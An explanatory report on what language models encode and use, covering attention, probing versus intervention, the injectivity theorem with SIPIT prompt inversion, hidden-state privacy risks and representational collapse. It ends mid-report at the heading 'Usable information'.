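# What language models encode, what they use, and how to explain their behaviour

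## How a language model stores its input and selects from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one short piece at a time. It converts every piece of the input into lists of numbers, keeps many of these lists in memory, and relies on some far more than others as it writes. Researchers who study these models' internals want to know what information the lists contain and which of it shaped a given answer.

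Suppose someone gives a model a 300-line lease and asks how much notice the tenant must give. The model answers "60 days", the figure on line 212, but leaves out that line 40 defines "days" as working days. The tenant's lawyer wants to know whether the model stored line 40 and the other 298 lines, and whether any of them affected the answer. The model could store a line without using it, so the two questions call for different evidence.

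### From tokens to hidden states

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that it learned in training. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for translation. The design has no built-in way to represent word order, so the paper adds a second list of numbers to each embedding to mark the token's position. The paper's base model used 512 numbers per token and a stack of six layers in each of its two halves. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96 layers.

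The list of numbers that a model holds for one token at one layer is that token's hidden state. Each layer changes it in two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a small feed-forward network (usually "MLP", for multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's list separately. Both steps add to the list instead of replacing it. Leaving aside some rescaling, the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gives the rule for a layer that receives the hidden states h as:

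h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

A hidden state is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. Such removal probably does happen, since Elhage, Nanda and colleagues saw hints that some components clear space by adding the negative of what they read.

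### How one token draws on earlier ones

The attention step consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies every hidden state by three learned matrices, which gives each token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value is the content that gets passed along. To update the current token, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each available token, which yields one score per token, and then turns the scores into shares. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V:

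Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Here d_k is the length of a key. The division keeps long keys from producing very large scores, which "Attention Is All You Need" suggests might stall training. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. The resulting attention weights are positive and sum to 1.

Suppose three tokens have scores of 4, 1 and 0 after the division. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The head then mixes the three values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by one more matrix, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

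Even the token with a score of 0 contributes 2% of the mixture. Softmax gives every available token some positive weight because the exponential of any finite score is positive, though the weight is tiny when the score is far below the highest. The model masks all later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights exactly zero, so information flows only forwards through the text. In the lease example, the question comes last, so the hidden states for line 40 cannot depend on it.

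Each attention weight also belongs to one head in one layer, so a low weight there doesn't show what the weights are in other heads. A neighbouring head might score the same three tokens 0, 1 and 4 and reverse the weights. Heads also move information from one token's residual stream to another's, as Elhage and colleagues stress, so a head in an early layer could copy the definition on line 40 into the hidden state of the word "days" on line 212. A later head that attends almost entirely to line 212 would then pick up both the word and the definition. Its weights from the answer back to line 40 would be near zero, even though the definition had reached the answer. Researchers still dispute how much attention weights show about what a model used.

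### The key-value cache

Dehghankar and Asudeh (2026), in *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem*, divide a language model's work into two phases. In prefilling, the model processes the whole prompt in a single parallel pass and computes keys and values for every token. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time and compares each new token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The model stores keys and values in the key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them at every step. Each step still takes more computation as the text gets longer, because every new token requires one comparison per stored key.

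During decoding, new tokens can access line 40 only through the keys and values that each layer computed from the line's hidden states, not through the words or hidden states themselves. The standard design keeps all these keys and values in a cache until decoding ends. Some systems save time with sparse attention, which reads only a selected subset of the cache at each step, or save memory with cache eviction, which permanently deletes entries.

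After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state at the latest position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities and picks a token. Much of the information in the hidden state is not visible in this output. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), earlier probing work found the residual stream rich and redundant compared with the output.

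### Four meanings of "encoded"

Saying that line 40 is "encoded" could mean any of four things, which the literature has not always distinguished. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews studies that refer to the quality, readability, extractability or usability of information, often without defining these terms.

| Claim | What it means for line 40 | What would establish it |
| --- | --- | --- |
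| Recoverable | Some procedure, however costly, could reconstruct the line from the model's internal state | A proof, or a working reconstruction |
| Readable | A simple trained reader, usually linear, can extract the definition from a hidden state | Accurate readings on leases the reader has never met |
| Used | Removing or changing the definition inside the model changes the answer | An experiment on the internal state |
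| Reported | The model states the definition in its answer or its visible reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering | The output itself |

Information that is recoverable in principle can be unreadable in practice. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted enemy messages in cipher, which carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans in the mathematical sense but are of no help to anyone who cannot decrypt them.

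A model can also give a different answer from the one that can be read from its hidden state. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) uses yes-or-no questions about cause and effect to compare how often a linear readout of the hidden state gives the answer that the evidence supports with how often the model's own "Yes" or "No" does. If the readout is right much more often than the model, the right answer was often readable when the model did not give it. The test for the readout is fairly strict. Its answer must flip when the causal direction in the question flips, and similar readouts along random directions in the hidden state must do no better than chance.

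A later claim among the four does not always imply the earlier ones. Later layers are not linear, so a model can use information that no linear readout would recover. "Used" also always means used for a particular output. For example, the model might use the information about working days in a closing remark but take the figure of 60 from line 212 alone.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to predict some property of the input or of the correct answer. For the lease, a researcher would run the model on a few thousand contracts, about half of which define days as working days, and save the hidden state at a chosen token and layer. They would then train a linear classifier to predict which definition applies and test it on new contracts. The language model stays frozen throughout, which is convenient but is also the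 method's main weakness. As Belinkov points out, a successful probe shows that the hidden state correlates with the property, but not whether the model uses that property in its own predictions. Even the correlation needs a check, because a flexible probe may memorise its training examples. A common control is to train the same probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, since the probe may be too weak.

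An intervention is a change to the model's internal state, made to see whether the output changes. A researcher can take a hidden state and subtract the direction that a probe relies on, or transplant a state from one run into another. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the transplant with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers and then stores the subtotal at a particular location. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the contents of that location with what the network produced there for 4, 5 and 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Researchers can also intervene on the cache. Dehghankar and Asudeh asked a model to sum a list of numbers and deleted a single token's entry from the cache. The error rose far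 more when the entry belonged to a number in the list than when it belonged to an irrelevant token.

### A network that stores what it does not use

The simplest case in which probing and intervention disagree is a network whose internal state is a pair of numbers (a, b) and whose output is b. A probe can learn to predict either number perfectly, because the state contains both, but the network uses only b. If the state is (3, 5), the output is 5. Changing the 3 to a 9 leaves the output at 5, while changing the 5 to a 6 makes it 6.

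Geiger and colleagues published a similar example, in which a network takes three numbers as input. One internal unit holds the exact sum of the first two numbers, and another holds the third. A probe can recover both values perfectly, but neither unit affects the output because their output weights are zero.

Something similar happens in networks that learned their task through training. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers, with two layers and one head per layer, on strings of nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Probes predicted the nesting depth at each point fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.67 on the harder versions of the task. Removing the directions the probes used did not lower the transformers' accuracy. Masking the attention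 link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 on a scale from 0 to 1, while masking a random link cut it by 0.014.

I would not read this as showing that the network ignores depth, however.

Further interventions on the queries and keys indicated that the same directions help determine where attention goes. Barez and colleagues warn that an unchanged output does not prove that information is unused, because a second copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour. One can rule that out in the toy network by inspecting every connection, but usually not in a large model.

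Human vision, like artificial networks, shows a gap between stored and used information. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, note that researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. They advise researchers who study brains or artificial networks to change or remove the information and check whether later stages change as expected.

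### Measuring information

Mutual information puts a number on how much one quantity reveals about another. It starts from entropy, H(X), which measures uncertainty about X: a fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit. The mutual information between X and Y is the uncertainty about X that knowing Y removes:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

If a and b in the toy network are independent coin flips, the internal state carries one bit of information about each, while the output carries one bit about b and none about a.

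That drop from one bit to zero illustrates the data-processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y). A later stage cannot hold more information about the input than an earlier stage on which it wholly depends. In a transformer, the inequality applies to the complete set of hidden states at layer 9, from which the model computes all of layer 10. A single hidden state, such as that of "days" on line 212, can hold more about line 40 at layer 10 than at layer 9, because attention has brought in information from other positions.

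It also applies to the last steps, from final hidden state to scores to chosen answer, where it is easy to misjudge which step loses information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a counterexample. Suppose the correct answer Z is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the final state equals Z, and the scores for answers 0 and 1 are 0 and Z − 2. The second score is then −2 or −1, always below 0, so the model always answers 0 and is wrong half the time. But Z can still be recovered exactly from the second score, so the information is lost only when the model picks the highest score.

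Some researchers define use in terms of mutual information. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) calls the information that the hidden state carries about the true answer "available" and the information that the model's choice carries about it "used". It divides the second by the first to get a "routing efficiency" between 0 and 1. This ratio is a useful summary of how much of the available information reaches the choice, but it is a weaker notion than causal use. If the toy network receives only inputs in which a and b are equal, its output carries a full bit about a, so the efficiency for a is 1 even though changing a still has no effect on the output.

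A probe's error gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a hidden state and a property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argues for using the most powerful probe available, since a better probe gives a tighter estimate. That is good advice for finding out what is recoverable, but someone who wants to know what is readable has reason to keep the probe simple.

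They also concluded from the data-processing inequality that the amount of information in a model's hidden states cannot be what makes them interesting. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, so the states cannot hold more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does. If no two sentences ever produce the same states, they hold exactly as much. The question then becomes how easily one can extract that information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* offers a measure that counts only what a limited family of readers can extract. By this measure, processing can create usable information, as decryption does, so the data-processing inequality fails. *Data Checklist* (2024) holds that nothing violates the inequality, because processing merely makes existing information more usable. Both are right, because they describe different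 quantities. A layer can make line 40 more readable than it was one layer below without adding any information that is recoverable in principle.

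## The view that everything in the prompt is preserved

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that different prompts almost surely leave a standard language model in different internal states. If two different leases left a model in exactly the same state, nobody could tell from that state which lease the model had read. The result holds even though some parts of a transformer seem likely to erase differences between prompts. Layer normalisation, a rescaling step inside each layer, turns a list of numbers and its double into almost the same list, and an attention head blends many values into one mixture.

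Their argument relies on the fact that a model only reads sequences of tokens. Layer normalisation loses information if its input can be any list of numbers, but a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many token sequences. Each hidden state is a point in a continuous space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If you place a finite number of points at random on a sheet of paper, the probability that any two land on exactly the same spot is zero. Hidden states aren't independent random points, so this comparison is only an intuition, and the proof requires further argument.

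### The theorem

Let r(s; θ) be the last-layer hidden state at the last token when a model with parameters θ reads the prompt s. Suppose that the initial parameters come from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and that training then takes T steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. With probability one, the following holds for all prompts s and s′ up to the maximum length:

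s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ_T) ≠ r(s′; θ_T)

A mapping with this property is injective. Besides smooth components, the theorem requires only that each layer have at least one attention head and each embedding at least four numbers.

Nikolaou and colleagues chose the last token's hidden state because the model predicts the next token from that state alone. Earlier work had shown that an untrained transformer produces a different full set of hidden states for each prompt. This is a weaker property, because two leases that differ only on line 40 could have different states at line 40 and still end in the same state at the last token.

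A result that holds "with probability one" can still fail for parameters that someone chooses deliberately. If an engineer gives two vocabulary items exactly the same embedding, any two prompts that differ only in which of those items they use will have the same internal representation. Two randomly drawn embeddings are identical with probability zero.

### The proof

The first step is to show that the network is a real-analytic function of its parameters, which means that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Polynomials and exponentials have this property. ReLU, an activation function that returns zero for negative inputs and returns positive inputs unchanged, lacks it because of the kink at zero. A transformer consists of matrix products, the exponentials and division in softmax, the square root in layer normalisation, and an activation function. If the activation function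 is analytic, so is the network, because sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are analytic, and so are quotients whose denominator is never zero.

Next, fix two different prompts and measure the squared distance between their final states:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide exactly where h is zero. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area. This can fail for functions that are not real-analytic, such as ReLU, which is zero on half the number line but not everywhere.

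One parameter setting that separates the two prompts is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere. If the prompts end in different tokens, we can set all the attention and MLP parameters to zero. The layers then add nothing, so the final state is the last token's embedding plus its position embedding, and we can give the two tokens different embeddings. If the prompts differ in length, we can separate them by giving their last positions different embeddings.

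The harder case is two prompts of equal length with the same last token, such as two leases that differ only in having "working" or "calendar" on line 40. Nikolaou and colleagues switch off every attention head but one, and set that head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the word that differs. They also make that word's value zero in one lease and nonzero in the other, so the difference reaches the final state. Trained models don't need to have these settings, because one such setting is enough to show that h is not zero everywhere.

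The parameter settings at which these two prompts collide therefore have measure zero, so choosing one at random has probability zero. There are only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair collides is also zero.

Training could in principle spoil this by steering the parameters into the exceptional set. One step of gradient descent on a loss L with step size η is

φ(θ) = θ − η∇L(θ)

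The danger is that a training step could collapse a whole region of parameter space onto a set of zero volume. For example, a single parameter θ with loss θ²/2 has gradient θ. With a learning rate of η = 1, every starting point lands on 0 after one step. With η = 0.5, the step only halves θ, so an interval of starting points becomes a shorter interval and no exact value has positive probability.

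In many dimensions, a training step flattens space only where the determinant of its matrix of derivatives is zero. This determinant is an analytic function of θ, so again it is enough to find one point where it isn't zero. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluate it with all parameters at zero and get (1 − η²‖w‖²)^d, where d is the embedding width and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the target distribution. This is positive because η and the length of w are both below 1. After any finite number of steps, the parameters therefore still have a density and miss the exceptional set with probability one. The same reasoning applies to training on small random batches.

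von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, carried the argument over to individual layers and to smooth versions of optimisers such as Adam. Gradient clipping and low-precision updates, both common in practice, fall outside this proof, and so does ReLU. The restriction on activation functions matters little for current designs: Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, and all of them use analytic ones. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* extends the theorem to a model's output, under the same assumptions. According to this 2026 paper, the complete list of next-token probabilities almost surely identifies the prompt too.

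### Searching for collisions

The theorem guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much. A difference in the thirtieth decimal place would satisfy it. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured how close real models come to a collision. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text, and Python code, and compared the last-token states of every pair, about 5 billion pairs in all. They found no collision in any model at any layer. For four of the models, the smallest distances were:

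| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Even the smallest entry is a thousand times their collision threshold of 10⁻⁶. The closest pairs they found for Llama and Mistral were mostly near-identical Python snippets, one of which had a few extra line breaks at the end.

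In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found that the numbers in a hidden state get larger with depth, which increases all distances. Once distances are divided by the average size of the states, the separation between the closest prompts stays roughly the same from layer to layer. The table therefore doesn't necessarily show that deeper layers separate prompts more sharply, although Nikolaou and colleagues interpret their GPT-2 results that way.

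Random sampling could miss collisions between very similar prompts, so Nikolaou and colleagues also ran a targeted search on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 3 1B. They took the ten prompts whose states lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, compared the results, and again found no collisions. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, a figure that matches Gemma's vocabulary size (about 34 billion pairs for each of the ten prompts).

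Another of their tests more directly concerns text that the model doesn't need. They took 10,000 passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the same request to complete "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next token is "dog" whatever the passage was about. Yet the final states, from which the models predicted "dog", still differed depending on the passage, and the closest two were 3.5 apart in Mistral and 6.2 apart in Llama.

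Nikolaou and colleagues also found no collisions in quantized models, which store their weights in fewer bits, including a 4-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The minimum distance more than doubled in the 8-bit models they report, but grew by only about 79% and 54% in the 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, so their statement that quantization more than doubled it does not hold for all of them. Rounding the hidden states is a harsher test than rounding the weights. When von Strauss rounded the states to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions.

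### Recovering the prompt with SIPIT

If every prompt produces unique hidden states, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that does this, SIPIT (Sequential Inverse Prompt via ITerative updates). It needs a copy of the model and the hidden states of all positions at one layer. It relies on the state at each position depending only on the tokens up to that point.

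Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the secret prompt is "ab". SIPIT runs the model on "a", "b" and "c" and compares each result with the first stored state. Only "a" matches. It then runs the model on "aa", "ab" and "ac" and compares each result with the second stored state. Only "ab" matches, so SIPIT has recovered the whole prompt.

This takes at most six tests, three per position, whereas there are nine possible two-letter prompts. The difference grows rapidly with prompt length. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of about 50,000, roughly that of GPT-2, SIPIT takes at most a million tests, while there are around 10⁹⁴ possible prompts.

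To decide which tokens to try first, SIPIT starts from an arbitrary embedding, adjusts it in the direction that brings the model's state closer to the stored one, and picks the real tokens nearest to the adjusted embedding. If the stored states are noisy, it still finds the right token as long as the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

Nikolaou and colleagues tried SIPIT on GPT-2 Small with 100 prompts of 20 tokens each. It recovered every token of every prompt in 28 seconds on average. A brute-force version that tested tokens in random order was equally accurate but took about 3,890 seconds. An older gradient-based method, HardPrompts, took longer still and recovered nothing. SIPIT also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts tried on 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, testing less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token on average.

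Ten of the 100 GPT-2 prompts were random strings of tokens, so the method wasn't just guessing plausible English. In a separate test with 100-token prompts, it recovered random strings faster than ordinary sentences.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied what happens when a search of this kind goes wrong. Their method also works through the prompt position by position, but it adjusts the embedding freely and picks a real token only at the end. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts in GPT-2 Small exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and five times as many candidate tokens. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the methods and was 27 to 47 times faster.

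Most of the method's errors were on very common tokens such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. The embeddings of these tokens lie close together, so a small inaccuracy leads to the wrong one. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits almost perfectly. It can detect its own mistakes without the original text by feeding the chosen token through the model and comparing the result with the stored state. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for exact ones. The failures in these experiments therefore came from the search, because the hidden states were still precise enough to show when a recovery was wrong.

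### Recovery from the last state alone

SIPIT's success is less surprising than the theorem, because SIPIT uses the hidden states at every position, and each of these starts out as the embedding of that position's own token. The theorem is the stronger claim that the last state alone identifies the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave the problem of efficiently recovering the prompt from that state to future work.

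In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a text approximately from its last token's hidden state. They trained a small network to convert that state into inputs for a second language model, which then reconstructed the text. On 16-token passages from Wikipedia, it recovered roughly half the tokens. As a control, they paired hidden states with unrelated texts, and performance collapsed, so the second model wasn't merely writing typical Wikipedia sentences.

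Reconstructions of longer passages were less accurate. Their word overlap with the original, scored from 0 to 1, fell from about 0.60 for 8 tokens to 0.36 for 64, though they preserved the topic much better than the wording. One original text listed 18 films submitted for Best Foreign Language Film at the 37th Academy Awards. The reconstruction also listed submissions for that award, but it had 14 films and named the 80th Academy Awards. Applied to the lease, a method like this might reveal that the document concerns a tenant's notice period but get the number of days wrong.

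The theorem implies that the missing details are still in the state, at least in exact arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues show only how much one trained reader could recover, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a practical reader could recover the rest.

### What losslessness leaves open

The theorem holds for randomly initialised networks as well as trained ones, even when each hidden state has only four numbers. An untrained network therefore preserves the definition of "days" on line 40 in the same sense as a capable model. Preservation in this sense comes from the architecture, so it does not show that a model has learned to use the definition.

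It also cannot show that later layers are able to extract the definition. SIPIT recovers text by running the model repeatedly on different guesses until one matches. A later layer can't do this, because it applies a fixed set of matrices and activation functions once. The definition on line 40 could therefore be recoverable from the last hidden state by searching, without being readable there or affecting the answer. The proof does not account for rounding on real computers either.

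Nikolaou and colleagues conclude, more boldly, that "if probes or inversion methods fail, it is not because the information is missing". This follows from the theorem for the last hidden state and for facts that the prompt settles. If a probe on that state fails to identify which definition of "days" the lease uses, the state still differs between the two versions, and some other procedure could in principle distinguish them.

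However, the claim has two limits. First, researchers often train probes on hidden states in the middle of a text, and a state on line 30 contains no information about a definition that first appears on line 40. Second, they also train probes to predict facts that the prompt doesn't contain, such as whether a court would enforce the lease. Injectivity guarantees only that the state identifies the prompt, so if the prompt leaves the answer open and the model never learned it, the state doesn't contain the answer.

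Even where the claim holds, a failed probe still suggests that the property isn't readable by a reader of that kind.

### Stored hidden states and privacy

The case for losslessness has its clearest practical consequence in privacy. An attacker, unlike a later layer, can search for the prompt that produced a hidden state, so privacy depends on whether the text can be recovered at all. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that anyone who stores or transmits them is handling the user's exact words. They think hidden states should carry the same data-protection duties as the text itself.

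They contrast this with a 2024 paper by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, which argued that a model's parameters are not personal data because training turns text into abstract mathematical representations. That argument concerns training data and the model's weights, not the hidden states that a model computes from a user's prompt. SIPIT can recover the prompt word for word from those hidden states.

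The risk arises wherever these states leave the user's control. In split inference, for example, a phone runs the first layers of a model and sends the hidden states to a server, which runs the rest. The text never leaves the phone, but a server that has the whole model could reconstruct it. Nikolaou and colleagues also mention leaked key-value caches. Their theorem covers hidden states but not the keys and values that the model computes from them, though an attacker could try the same guess-and-check method on those.

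Attackers may not need to recover the prompt exactly, or to have the hidden states from every position. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the meaning of a prompt from a single hidden state of Llama 3.2 1B, a list of 2,048 numbers. Because the model's weights are public, the attackers could generate their own training set of 2.68 million prompts with the matching states. Słowikowski and Majewski point out that an approximate reconstruction may still expose a name or a diagnosis, and their own method recovered distinctive words best. They recommend treating last-layer hidden states as just as sensitive as the original text. Adding noise to the states might protect users while making the model's output somewhat worse, but they did not test any defences.

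## The view that information is lost or becomes unreadable in practice

A deployed model processes the lease once, usually in 16-bit arithmetic. Several research groups argue that under these conditions a model loses information or keeps it in a form it cannot use. Their arguments are compatible with the injectivity theorem, which assumes exact arithmetic and puts no limit on how long a search may take.

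### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, proved that the last-token states of certain prompts get arbitrarily close as the prompts get longer. Take a sequence of n tokens and a second sequence that repeats the last token once more. Assume that all token representations stay bounded and that the effect of the positional encoding fades to zero with distance. Then for any ε > 0, however small, and all sufficiently large n,

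‖v_n − v\*_{n+1}‖₁ < ε

where v_n and v\*_{n+1} are the last-layer hidden states at the last tokens of the two sequences.

The proof starts with one attention step. Because the scores are bounded, every token's attention weight shrinks towards zero as n grows, so one extra copy of the last token changes the mixture less and less. Both sequences end in the same token, so the layer adds these nearly equal mixtures to identical states. The results are almost equal, and the same argument applies to the next layer.

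Suppose an attention head spreads its attention evenly over a row of zeros that ends in a single one. Zeros have the value 0, ones have the value 1, and the last token's state already contains the number 1. In a row of 100 digits, the head adds 1/100 to that number, giving 1.0100. If a second one is added to the end of the row, the head adds 2/101, giving 1.0198. For a row of 1,000 digits, the two results are 1.0010 and 1.0020. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many language models use, has no number between 1 and about 1.0078, so both of these results round to 1 and the difference between the rows is lost.

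This is consistent with the result of Nikolaou and colleagues, who fix a maximum prompt length. For any fixed maximum, the smallest distance between two states is positive, but it can fall as the maximum rises. One of the closest pairs in their search, two Python snippets that differed by a few final line breaks, resembles the pairs in the collapse theorem. Von Strauss found a similar trend in Llama 3 and Qwen models. For the prompt pairs that were hardest to separate, the distance between states per differing token shrank as the prompts got longer.

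The theorem depends on its assumption about positional encodings. Barbero and colleagues give a counterexample in which the attention scores alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 for one sequence and 0, 1, 0, 1 for the other. The total difference between the two sets of attention weights stays at about 0.92 however long the sequences get. Many current models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. These rotations do not fade with distance, so it is unclear how far the theorem covers these models, and measurements are stronger evidence than the proof.

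Barbero and colleagues measured this in Gemma 7B, an open Google model that uses rotary encodings. They compared the final states for a sequence of ones and the same sequence with an extra one added. At around 50 digits, the difference between the states was close to the smallest that the number format can represent. Using random digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the states well apart.

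They also tested Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, on simple tasks. They showed it a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. At about 300 digits, it began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first. The hint "It's not necessarily a 1, check carefully" helped a great deal, as did replacing the ones with alternating digits.

The hint's effect makes me doubt that the model had lost the zero. The hint contains no information about the digits, so a model that answers correctly when given the hint must have stored the zero. Without the hint, the model may well have stored the zero too but failed to use it, although a hint placed before the digits could have changed how the model encoded them.

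In the counting tests, Gemini had to add up a row of ones, count the ones in a row of digits, or count how often a word occurred in a sentence. Its errors grew quickly with length, and 100 was by far its most common answer, which suggests that it was estimating. This may be partly because softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so a head passes on proportions more easily than totals. A transformer with no positional encodings and no mask on later tokens would give each digit the same state in "10" as in "1100", because half of the digits are ones in both. Real models have positional encodings and a mask, but collapse still limits counting. If n ones and n + 1 ones produce the same rounded state, the model must get at least one of the two counts wrong.

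### Paths through the network and attention sinks

In the 2024 paper, Barbero and colleagues also examine how sensitive the final state is to each input token. The concern comes from graph neural networks, which pass information between connected nodes. Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that "over-squashing" in these networks means a node has to compress information from a growing number of other nodes into a fixed-length list. In a transformer, information either stays at its position from one layer to the next or moves to a later position. Barbero and colleagues multiply the attention weights along each possible path, with an allowance for information that stays in place, and add up the products. The sensitivity is at most a constant times this sum.

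In a prompt of five tokens and a model of three layers, 15 paths lead from the first token to the last position, three lead from the fourth token, and one leads from the fifth. This fits Gemini's better performance when the zero came first, and would favour line 40 of the lease over a definition near the end. However, having many paths permits a large influence without guaranteeing one. The derivation also treats attention weights as fixed, so it leaves out the influence a token has by changing where later tokens attend.

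Trained models seem to learn to limit this mixing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) studies attention sinks, tokens that attract most of a head's attention despite having little meaning. The sink is usually the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text. In Llama 3.1 405B, 78% of heads gave this token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 46% in the 8B version.

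One head in Gemma 7B attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker, which acts as a sink. The marker's value vector is very small, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream and in effect switches the head off. When Barbero and colleagues changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma's hidden states if they had removed the marker. They also trained small models on equal amounts of text cut into different lengths. Models trained on only 128 tokens at a time developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches developed strong ones.

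Sinks therefore slow the collapse, which is one reason not to extrapolate from rows of ones to leases. They do this by making tokens less sensitive to one another, so they may also limit how far information from the definition on line 40 spreads.

### How many bits a hidden state can hold

Finite precision also limits how many prompts any model's hidden states can distinguish, however well the model has learned. The following arithmetic is this report's own. A hidden state of GPT-2 Small is a list of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, it holds at most 12,288 bits, so it can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ different values. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and specifying one of them takes about 15.6 bits. There are therefore about 2¹²³⁰⁶ possible prompts of 788 tokens, which is more than the number of possible states, so some of these prompts must share a last-token state. The same is true at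 every greater length up to GPT-2's limit of 1,024 tokens.

For Llama-3.1-8B, with 4,096 numbers per state and about 17 bits per token, the limit is near 3,860 tokens. The model accepts about 128,000.

The count does not show that two real leases collide. Nearly all of those possible prompts are gibberish, and ordinary prose is much more predictable than random tokens. At four bits per token, for example, the limit for GPT-2 Small would be 3,072 tokens, three times what the model accepts. For Llama it would be 16,384 tokens, well within the model's range.

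This limit does not apply to the full key-value cache, because the cache grows with the prompt. In GPT-2 Small, each token adds a key and a value, of 768 numbers each, in every one of the 12 layers. At 16 bits per number, that is 294,912 bits per token, while 15.6 bits are enough to identify the token. A long prompt can therefore exceed the capacity of the last state and still fit easily in the cache.

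Most tests of recovery have used much shorter prompts. The SIPIT experiments used prompts of at most 100 tokens, and *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) used 32 or 64. A trained network that received the full trajectory of hidden states recovered 94% of Bell's GPT-2 prompts exactly. Bell also tried to hide prompts by adding random noise to a single hidden state, in 1,536 configurations. No configuration both kept the model's predictions reasonably intact and gave reasonable protection against an attacker who knew the shape of the noise and had a list of candidate prompts. Hidden states evidently have more than enough capacity to encode prompts this short.

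### Usable information

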